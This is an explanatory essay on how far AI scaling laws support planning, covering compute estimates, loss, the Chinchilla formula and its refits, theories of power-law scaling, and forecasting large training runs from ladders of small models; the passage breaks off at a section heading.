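# How Far AI Scaling Laws Can Be Planned Around, and What the Engineering of Large Parallel Training Runs Adds

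## The case for planning around scaling laws, and the terms it needs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a neural network's prediction error to the amount of computation used to train it, the amount of data it learned from, or its size. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values, which an automatic procedure sets from examples. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted such formulas to language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and similar assistants.

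AI laboratories use scaling laws to choose the size of their next model. Investors pay for data centres because they expect more computation to yield more capable systems. The European Union has tied legal duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, and forecasters try to predict when machines will gain abilities that none has yet. But a scaling law directly gives only a model's error in predicting text. Getting from that error to a budget, a law or a date requires several further assumptions, and stating them requires a few technical terms.

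### Models, tokens and training

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), one token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

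The adjustable values inside the network are its parameters, or weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual tokens more probable. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

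A newly pretrained model continues text well but does not behave like an assistant. Developers then train it further, often on example answers and often with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Meta avoided the more complex reinforcement learning algorithms for Llama 3 because they tend to be less stable and harder to scale. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the whole sequence as building a large computer, pretraining a model on it, and then using reinforcement learning and other techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities.

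### Counting compute

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting what happens to one token. As the model computes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and as Kaplan and colleagues reckon it, this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Two plus four is six.

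For the largest Llama 3 model, the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros), close to Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the passage, which grows with the length of the passage. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, that work would add only about 4% to the forward pass for a model of this shape reading 8,192 tokens at a time.

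Two details of the counting matter more. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, D includes repeated tokens, so a model that goes 164 times through 61 billion tokens has trained on 10 trillion. In a mixture-of-experts model, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts, N usually counts only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention in its estimates for published models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Trinity Large has nearly as many total parameters as the largest Llama 3 and trained on more text, but it used roughly a twenty-ninth of the compute.

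One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak that goes into useful model computation. The two methods can give very different results. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) estimates that an unnamed model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 chip-hours of training used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. For the 6ND rule to give the same answer, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's examples. The chips probably ran at lower utilisation than assumed, or did substantial work besides plain pretraining.

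### What loss measures

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it did not see in training. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a sentence begins "The bridge was closed for" and the next token is "repairs". If the model gave "repairs" a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is 1.39. The loss would be 4.61 at a probability of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5, and zero at 1. Each doubling of the probability lowers the loss by 0.69.

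The loss on a longer text is the average of the losses on its tokens. If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the losses are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and the average is 1.03, with most of it coming from the third token. A model that gave the correct token a probability of about 36% every time would have the same average loss.

Loss is also called log-perplexity. In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the first ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The steps look small, and they apply to only one kind of text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test material as a fixed snapshot of company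 code. A loss of 0.9 on code isn't comparable to a loss of 0.9 on novels, because loss depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens.

No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the preceding words often don't determine the next one. After "The bridge was closed for", the next word could be "repairs" or "three". The part of the loss that no amount of scale can remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI does not know how large the irreducible loss is for its own test data.

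### The planning argument

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a very short version of the argument in the essay *Three Observations* in 2025: a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that view every tenfold increase in resources buys about the same further step, and anyone who knows the future resources knows roughly what is coming. Spelled out for training compute, the argument has four premises:

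1. The loss of a training run can be predicted from its compute.
2. Loss predicts what the trained model can do.
3. The relation between compute and ability can be turned into dates, although training methods keep changing.
4. The planned compute can be delivered as working training.

If all four hold, someone who knows how much compute developers will buy, and when, can roughly predict what AI will be able to do and in which year.

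If loss could not be predicted, a laboratory could find out whether a design works at full scale only by paying for the full-scale run. Small experiments would lose most of their value, since a method that performs best on small models might do worse than others on large ones, and the laboratory would have no warning. The other steps of the argument therefore depend on loss being predictable.

Loss could also fall exactly as forecast without anyone being able to tell what the new model will be good at. Customers pay for finished tasks and regulators worry about particular dangers, and loss measures neither. A planner might then spend heavily on an improvement that no user notices, or be surprised by an ability that nobody had prepared for. The premise that lower loss brings new abilities has a weak and a strong form, which are easily confused. The weak form is that abilities of some sort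 will appear. Pachocki is making this claim when he expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and adds that he does not know what they will be. Planning a defense against automated hacking, for example, requires the strong form, which specifies which ability arrives at which loss.

A scaling law relates performance to compute, not time, so predicting a date also requires estimates of how fast compute will grow and how fast methods will improve. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a training method needs to reach a given loss or score. Suppose an ability needs ten times the compute of today's largest run, and the compute used in the largest run triples every year. The ability is then about two years away. If better methods also cut the required compute to a third every year, it is about one year away. The scaling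 law for the old method could be correct in both cases. So if the pace of improvement in methods can't be foreseen, a planner may know what a given amount of compute would achieve with today's methods and still get the year wrong.

The premise about delivery concerns engineering. Meta used up to 16,384 chips for its largest Llama 3 model, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 67 days without interruption. But the chips must constantly exchange results, and they break, wait for each other, or repeat work lost in a crash. A run can also go wrong numerically or have a software bug that nobody notices for weeks. In any of these cases, even if every other premise holds, the developer has paid for the compute but gets the model late or gets a worse one than the curve predicted.

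### Who is planning, and for what

How predictable is predictable enough depends on the decision, and the people who cite scaling laws are making quite different ones.

A laboratory sizing its next run has the narrowest question, which is how many parameters and tokens will give the lowest loss for a fixed budget. Meta answered this for Llama 3 by training small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and extending the fitted curve to 3.8 × 10²⁵, an extrapolation distance of 3,800 (the predicted run used 3,800 times the compute of the largest run in the fit). The fitted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion and 15.6 trillion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a team for such work. Its head, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as finding out "how to turn compute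 into smarter models", and much of it is reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute. A laboratory relies heavily on loss being predictable and on the run working, but hardly at all on predicted dates. It can also correct itself by running another small experiment or stopping a bad run early, and it stands to lose some months of a cluster's time.

Investors in data centres are committed for much longer. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing shows $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. Most of the remainder falls between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The same article relays a Reuters report on an earlier draft, in which about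 80% of at least $518 billion in expected spending was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Investors need not care about the best ratio of parameters to tokens, or even about the failure of a single run, since the same chips can serve customers with finished models, but they do need customers to pay enough, soon enough. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the prospectus that revenue depends on how much customers use, that many infrastructure costs are fixed, and that slower growth than expected could strain the company's cash and raise the risk of default. For an investor, a forecast that is right about what models will be able to do but five years too early may be as bad as a wrong one.

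A government that sets a compute threshold uses compute as a stand-in for danger. Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The trade publication PPC Land reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, so companies must forecast their own compute. The European Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. A model estimated at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, though the margin doesn't matter for the largest Llama 3, which is at nearly four times the threshold. The count also covers more than the 6ND figure for pretraining. It includes later training and the generation of private synthetic data, but not failed experiments or safety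 tests. A developer who generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

The threshold works tolerably without a fine-grained link between loss and particular tasks, as long as most of the models worth supervising lie above it and most of the others below. But a number in a statute stays fixed while methods change. If an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP comes to need a tenth of that, the threshold will be too high until someone lowers it.

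Forecasters rely on scaling curves most heavily when they predict distant abilities, such as when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers. They need every premise to hold at once, over the longest extrapolation distance, and no small experiment can settle the matter beforehand. In one such forecast, Pachocki's essay suggests that AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, by analogy with the sudden run of mathematical results from OpenAI's model at a loss of 0.76. Such an avalanche would change the methods that today's curves describe. Unlike a laboratory, though, a forecaster can give a wide range of dates and still be useful. Someone deciding whether to begin safety work now may only need to know that an ability could plausibly arrive within five years, not the exact year.

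## How a scaling law predicts loss

The planning argument begins with the claim that a developer can know a run's loss before paying for the run. Researchers train up to a few hundred small models, fit a formula with five constants to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model.

### History: from Hestness to Chinchilla

Scaling laws are power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies the other by the same factor, so the relationship is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Joel Hestness and colleagues, 2017) reported such lines for neural networks' error plotted against the amount of training data.

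Three years later, Kaplan and colleagues found power laws in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. In their fits, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by 5%, and each tenfold increase in compute, if allocated well, cut it by 11%. They advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models, and developers did. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

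Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too large for their data. They based this on training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and checked it with one large run. The resulting model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute. It predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts. They point out that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained some of the test text, which would inflate its results. Most later work starts from their formula, often known as the Chinchilla law.

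### The formula

The Chinchilla law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and N^a means N raised to the power a. The other five letters are constants, which researchers obtain by fitting. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, credit Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) with the first formula of this shape.

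E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^a, the size term, is the extra loss that a model with N parameters would have even after perfect training, because a network of limited size can only approximate the ideal predictor. B/D^b, the data term, is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. Because the terms add, neither parameters nor data can fully replace the other. A model of unlimited size trained on D tokens would still have a loss of E + B/D^b.

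Statistical theory suggests this division into terms but doesn't give the values of the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues note that theory gives a size exponent of about 1/2 for very simple networks, and that the data exponent should be at most 1/2. They measured 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. These values describe the models they trained, and no theory they cite would have predicted them.

### Splitting a compute budget

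With a fixed budget C, the rule C ≈ 6ND means that a larger model gets fewer tokens. Making the model 1% larger shrinks the size term by about a percent of itself (0.34% if a is 0.34), while the 1% fewer tokens raise the data term by about b percent of itself. The split is best when the gain and the cost are equal:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the same condition. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best model size, and the best number of tokens follows:

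N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

Here G is (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)), which does not depend on the budget. The two exponents add up to one because N times D must grow in proportion to C. When a and b are equal, both exponents are one half, so if the budget grows a hundredfold, the optimal model is ten times as large and is trained on ten times as many tokens.

Putting the best N back into the size term shows how loss depends on compute. At the best split the data term is always a/b times the size term, so the two shrink together:

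L − E = K / C^(ab/(a+b))

where K combines the other constants. The left side is the reducible loss, and ab/(a+b) is its compute exponent. This exponent is smaller than either a or b, because each extra operation has to pay for both parameters and tokens.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law, and the following example uses its constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

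| Compute (FLOP) | Best parameters | Best tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 0.166 | 0.158 | 2.141 |
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.960 |

Increasing compute a hundredfold, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, removes 56% of the reducible loss but only 8.5% of the total loss. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 11.8% to 14.1%, and it would not exceed 16.2% at any scale. Another hundredfold increase, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would lower the loss by 0.08, less than half as much as the first.

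The formula also shows that Gopher had too little training data for its size. Its 280 billion parameters give a size term of 0.050, while its 300 billion training tokens give a data term of 0.132. Chinchilla's terms are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075. The difference in total loss is small, 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, but with the best split between parameters and tokens, DeepMind could have reached Gopher's loss with only about half the compute it used.

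The best ratio in the table is 18 to 20 tokens per parameter, close to the common rule of thumb of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this ratio minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects many users may train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run.

### Two answers about the best split

If compute (C) increases a hundredfold, the exponents from Kaplan and colleagues imply a model 29 times as large, trained on only 3.5 times as many tokens (model size N grows as C^0.73 and token count D as C^0.27). The exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues imply increasing both model size and token count about tenfold. Both groups trained the same general kind of network and measured the same kind of loss.

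Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the loss drops as they do. The 2020 study used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models, and used losses from partway through as estimates for shorter runs. At those points the learning rate hadn't finished falling, so the losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned for the shorter lengths. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million.

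Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a more mundane cause in how the 2020 study counted parameters. A language model begins by looking up each token in a table of numbers, the embedding, whose entries are also parameters. The 2020 study left these out because the curves looked cleaner without them. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but in a model with about 10 million other parameters, the embedding makes up half the total. The partial count therefore grows faster than the true size as models get bigger, so model size seems to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

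To test this, they used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 model sizes across the 2020 study's range, and counted parameters in the 2020 way. The exponent for model size was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embedding parameters gave 0.74. Switching from the 2020 kind of schedule to the Chinchilla kind only raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas the explanation from Hoffmann's group predicts a decrease. These models are tiny, but they are in the size range where the counting error distorts the exponent.

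*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), a larger reproduction, broadly agrees. Its new runs copied the 2020 study's counting and its warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value, and the result was close to one of the original fits. According to Pearce and Song's summary, the paper ranks the counting as the largest cause of the discrepancy, followed by a warm-up too long for small models and incomplete tuning of the training settings.

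Poor tuning may be a general problem for laws fitted to small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. They found no visible law with 4 combinations, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were easier to tune, with the share of combinations that came close to the best loss rising from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. They also found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This is compatible with the embedding explanation, because they tested how well each count predicts loss, and a count can predict loss well but still give a different exponent for the best split.

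The two laws also have different exponents for how fast loss falls with compute, about 0.05 in the 2020 law and 0.178 in the refitted Chinchilla law. Most of this gap arises because the 2020 formula has no E, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, while the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the reducible part. When Pearce and Song fitted a formula without E to their artificial small-model curves, they got 0.066 to 0.069. Leaving out E does little harm at small scale, where the reducible loss is large, but it matters when extrapolating. With an exponent of 0.05, the example's loss of 2.14 at 10²² FLOP would fall to 1.70 at 10²⁴, which is below the refitted law's irreducible loss.

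### The mistake in the published fit

Hoffmann's group had estimated the best split in three ways, and the only one that involved fitting the full formula disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 245 runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. They excluded five runs with extremely few tokens per parameter, which the formula fitted badly, and repeated the fit on the remaining 240.

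They found two faults. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, because the original team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The team later confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper's margins of error were so narrow. It put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

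| | Published fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E, irreducible loss | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Compute exponent of reducible loss | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Predicted loss at 10²² FLOP | 2.11 | 2.14 |
| Predicted loss at 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| Predicted loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The corrected constants imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published constants implied about 70. The practical advice therefore still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that it also holds when the original analysis is deliberately altered. But the best ratio is still uncertain at large scale. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40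 tokens per parameter is compatible with their fit. Meta's fit for the largest Llama 3 model, on different data, gave about 41.

The published estimate of the irreducible loss, E, held up less well. It differs from the corrected estimate by 0.124, about four times the standard error of the corrected one. That difference is two thirds of the reduction in loss from the hundredfold increase in compute in the example above. At 10²⁶ FLOP the published fit predicts a loss of 1.79, which is below the corrected E and therefore impossible under the corrected fit for a model of any size. The corrected value also depends on excluding the five awkward runs, and including them raises E to 1.89. The uncertainty in E doesn't affect a laboratory's choice of model size, because the best split doesn't depend on E. It does affect estimates of how much improvement is left, since at 10²⁴ FLOP the published fit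 leaves 45% more reducible loss than the corrected one.

### Why power laws appear

A good explanation of the law would also say where it ends. There are several candidates, and they put the end in different places.

The most common view traces the power law to the data. Suppose that text contains many separate things to learn, such as facts, words or skills, and that the frequency of the i-th most common one is proportional to 1/i^s, with s above 1. If a model learns only the m most common, its remaining loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the rest, which shrinks roughly as 1/m^(s−1), a power law. A related view treats learning as fitting a complicated surface in increasing detail, and the exponent again depends on the structure of the data. If either account is right, the exponent may differ between kinds of text, and the curve should bend where the pattern in the data stops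 holding, for instance if the frequency of rare skills falls faster than 1/i^s. Finding where it bends requires measuring the rare end of the distribution.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trace the cause to the geometry of the network. A model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions is the model's width. The models they discuss have at most a few thousand dimensions but must represent tens of thousands of tokens, plus more concepts, so the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and each overlap causes some confusion between concepts. When many directions share a space of m dimensions, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width should halve this part of the loss, largely regardless of how often each concept occurs.

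One set of experiments tested the idea with a toy network that compressed 1,000 possible features into m numbers, with m between 10 and 100, and then tried to recover them. A training setting controlled how much superposition the network used. With little superposition, the network kept only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss fell as about 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns, and faster only for very uneven ones. In four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/width^0.91, close to the predicted 1/width.

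This is decent evidence that real models are in the strong superposition regime. It is weaker evidence that superposition causes the whole size term, because developers usually make wider models deeper too, and the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth must contribute and that they have not rigorously solved even the toy network. They suggest that this kind of scaling is nearing its limits, since further widening is possible but inefficient, and models between 70 and 700 billion parameters have mostly grown deeper. They think future scaling will depend on how loss falls with depth, which they had not yet studied.

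In a later paper, *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that loss falls as 1/width and as 1/depth. They argue that depth helps because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, so if a developer scales width and depth in proportion, N grows as the cube of either one and the size term falls as 1/N^(1/3). They also derive an exponent of 1/3 for training time, which applies to data too when each step uses fresh text. This exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. As the predictions become confident, the signal for further correction fades, and progress slows in a regular way.

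With a and b both equal to 1/3, the compute exponent ab/(a+b) is 1/6, or 0.167. The two Chinchilla fits give 0.155 and 0.178, one on either side of this value. Liu and Gore fitted the time exponent freely for four models from the public Pythia family and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for the width and depth laws is weaker because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes. Many of the paper's other fits also fix the exponents at their theoretical values, so they show only that the data are consistent with those values.

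If this account is correct, better data and better designs change the constants A and B but not the exponents, and the law should continue down to the irreducible loss for as long as developers use networks of this general kind. Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited more by the number of training steps than by the supply of fresh text, so reusing data might keep the loss falling. If so, the law would hold for much longer than the data-based view implies, at least as far as the supply of text is concerned. Liu and Gore also suggest that both theories could be right, each for a different stage of training. The data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 predicted from the statistics of language matches early training, while later training follows a steeper curve, with an exponent close to 1/3.

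### A regularity without a known range

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to individual molecules. The comparison is apt, but physicists know what the ideal gas law assumes. It treats molecules as taking up no room and not attracting one another, so physicists know in advance that it will fail at high pressure or close to the point where the gas turns liquid. There is no agreed account of what the scaling law assumes. It is an empirical pattern that has held over the range where people have checked it, and a close fit inside that range is weak evidence that it will hold outside it.

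*Skaling* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss across a large set of runs from a model family called Farseer, yet its error on the most distant extrapolations is about three times its error within the fitted range. The paper's improved formula roughly halves the error within that range but barely reduces it on the most distant predictions, where its error is 2.32, against 2.46 for the Chinchilla formula.

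The original data also showed signs of bending. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest budgets, the lines gave different predictions, and they warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for large budgets. Caballero and colleagues build such bends into the law itself, using a formula that joins several power laws with smooth breaks between them. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with the simpler forms. But a break far beyond the largest run in a fit would leave little trace in the data, so no formula fitted to that data could rule it out.

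The one early attempt to name a limit shows how hard this is. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws would eventually contradict each other, because the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss that the slowly growing data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. The largest Llama 3 run has since used about 40 times that much compute. Much of the contradiction came from the mistaken split of compute between model size and data. If data grows as the square root of compute, as in the Chinchilla law, the loss that the data allows falls almost as fast as the loss predicted from compute (exponents of 0.048 and 0.050), so the two curves barely converge. The contradiction was evidence of an error in the formulas and did not establish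 where language models would stop improving.

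## Predicting one large run from small ones

Nobody knows in advance where a scaling law will fail, so developers planning a large run usually train a ladder of small models instead of relying only on published constants. The models in a ladder use the same recipe as the planned one, at increasing compute budgets. Developers fit a curve to the models' losses, test it on somewhat larger runs, and only then extend it to full size. Delphi, a suite of 88 language models from the open research project Marin, is a well-documented recent example.

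### Training the ladder

Delphi's ladder has 81 models at seven compute budgets, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At each budget the team trained models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Their losses form a U when plotted against model size, and the bottom of the U marks the best split between parameters and tokens. A curve fitted through the bottoms, usually L = E + K/C^k, then gives a forecast of the loss at any larger budget. Meta's ladder for Llama 3 worked the same way, with 133 runs at ten budgets, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

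The smaller runs take very little compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. They also expect a few widely spaced sizes to be more informative than many similar ones.

### Settings that transfer between sizes

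A ladder is only useful if every model on it is about equally well trained. That depends on the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between updates). Developers can try hundreds of combinations on a tiny model but not on the large one, so they need a rule for using good settings from small models to set those of larger ones.

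Maximal update parametrisation, or µP, is the best-known rule. Greg Yang, Edward Hu, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues described it in 2021. It starts from the arithmetic in a layer of width n, where each unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds the products. Before training, the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Making the initial weights proportional to 1/√n therefore keeps the sum the same size at any width.

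Updates add up instead of cancelling, because each training step pushes all n weights in the direction that corrects the unit's output for the text just seen. With Adam, a common update algorithm, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, so the sum shifts by about n times the learning rate. The learning rate therefore has to fall as 1/n to keep that shift constant. A layer ten times as wide needs a tenth of the learning rate. At the old rate, each step would change the layer's output ten times too much. µP has a rule of this kind for each type of layer. Together, these rules let every layer learn as fast as it can without its outputs growing out of control as the network widens, so settings tuned on a narrow model should stay close to the best ones for a wide model.

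The number of training tokens changes as well as the width. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a similar rule that also lowers the learning rate for longer runs, in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.3. The reference run used 2.5 billion tokens and the largest used 628 billion, so this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth.

Another approach is to measure the best learning rate at several sizes and fit a scaling law to the results. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives a formula for a later Marin model in which doubling either the width or the number of tokens lowers the learning rate by 21%, while doubling the batch size raises it by 41%. The width effect is much weaker than under µP, probably because Marin used a different update algorithm. Lourie and colleagues think several transfer methods work reasonably well because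 larger models are less sensitive to their settings in the first place.

### Fitting, holding out and extrapolating

Marin's team fitted its curve to the 81 small runs and tested it on seven larger ones: three at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The three runs at each of the two lower budgets used different random seeds, which shows how much the loss varies by chance. The largest run had 25 billion parameters and used over 300 times as much compute as the largest single run in the fit. Marin reports that its final loss came within 0.2% of a forecast the team had registered in advance.

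A small percentage error in predicted loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. On the refitted Chinchilla law, loss falls by about 16% between 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP, so an error of 0.2% is about a hundredth of the predicted improvement. Lowering loss by 0.2% would take about 11% more compute, and lowering it by 1% would take about 1.7 times the compute.

*Meta Models* (2026), a paper by other researchers, compared several forecasts for the same seven runs. The Marin team's forecast had a mean error of 0.018, which is 0.6% to 0.9% for losses between 2 and 3. The team's forecast for the largest run was therefore more accurate than its average, probably in part because of luck. A plain Chinchilla fit to the same 81 runs had a mean error of 0.149, eight times as large as the team's. The paper's method, which uses a general-purpose statistical model to correct a Chinchilla fit, had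 a mean error of 0.009. But the results were already available when the method was tested, and its error grew from 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³.

### Why the error grows with distance

Some of this growth comes from error in the fitted exponent. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 2% after a tenfold extrapolation, 6% after 300-fold and 10% after 10,000-fold. If the irreducible loss is known and the power law holds, the error grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation factor, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also shows.

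In practice, the irreducible loss, E, has to be estimated in the same fit, which is hard to do from small models. Most of their improvement comes from the reducible part of the loss, so a fit with a higher E and a steeper exponent can match their losses almost as well as one with a lower E and a shallower exponent. The choice between them matters a great deal far from the data, because E's share of the predicted loss grows with compute, from 85% at 10²² FLOP to 97% at 10²⁶ on the refitted Chinchilla law.

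Lourie and colleagues made several independent fits, each to 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. That uncertainty can change which design is predicted to be better at large scale. The same team compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a network at a manageable size. Putting them before each main computation, called pre-norm, gave better results at every size near the data. The curves suggested that the alternative, post-norm, would eventually do better if each design had its own E, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one.

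A forecast therefore needs an error range that includes the uncertainty in E. One way to estimate this range is to refit the curve many times on random selections of the runs and see how far the forecasts spread. *Ambiguous Fits* uses a more cautious method, which finds the best fit and then searches all the fits that are nearly as good for the one with the highest forecast loss. A budget that still makes sense at that loss doesn't depend on having picked the right fit. Neither method covers the possibility that the formula itself is wrong outside the range of the data.

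### What spoils a fit

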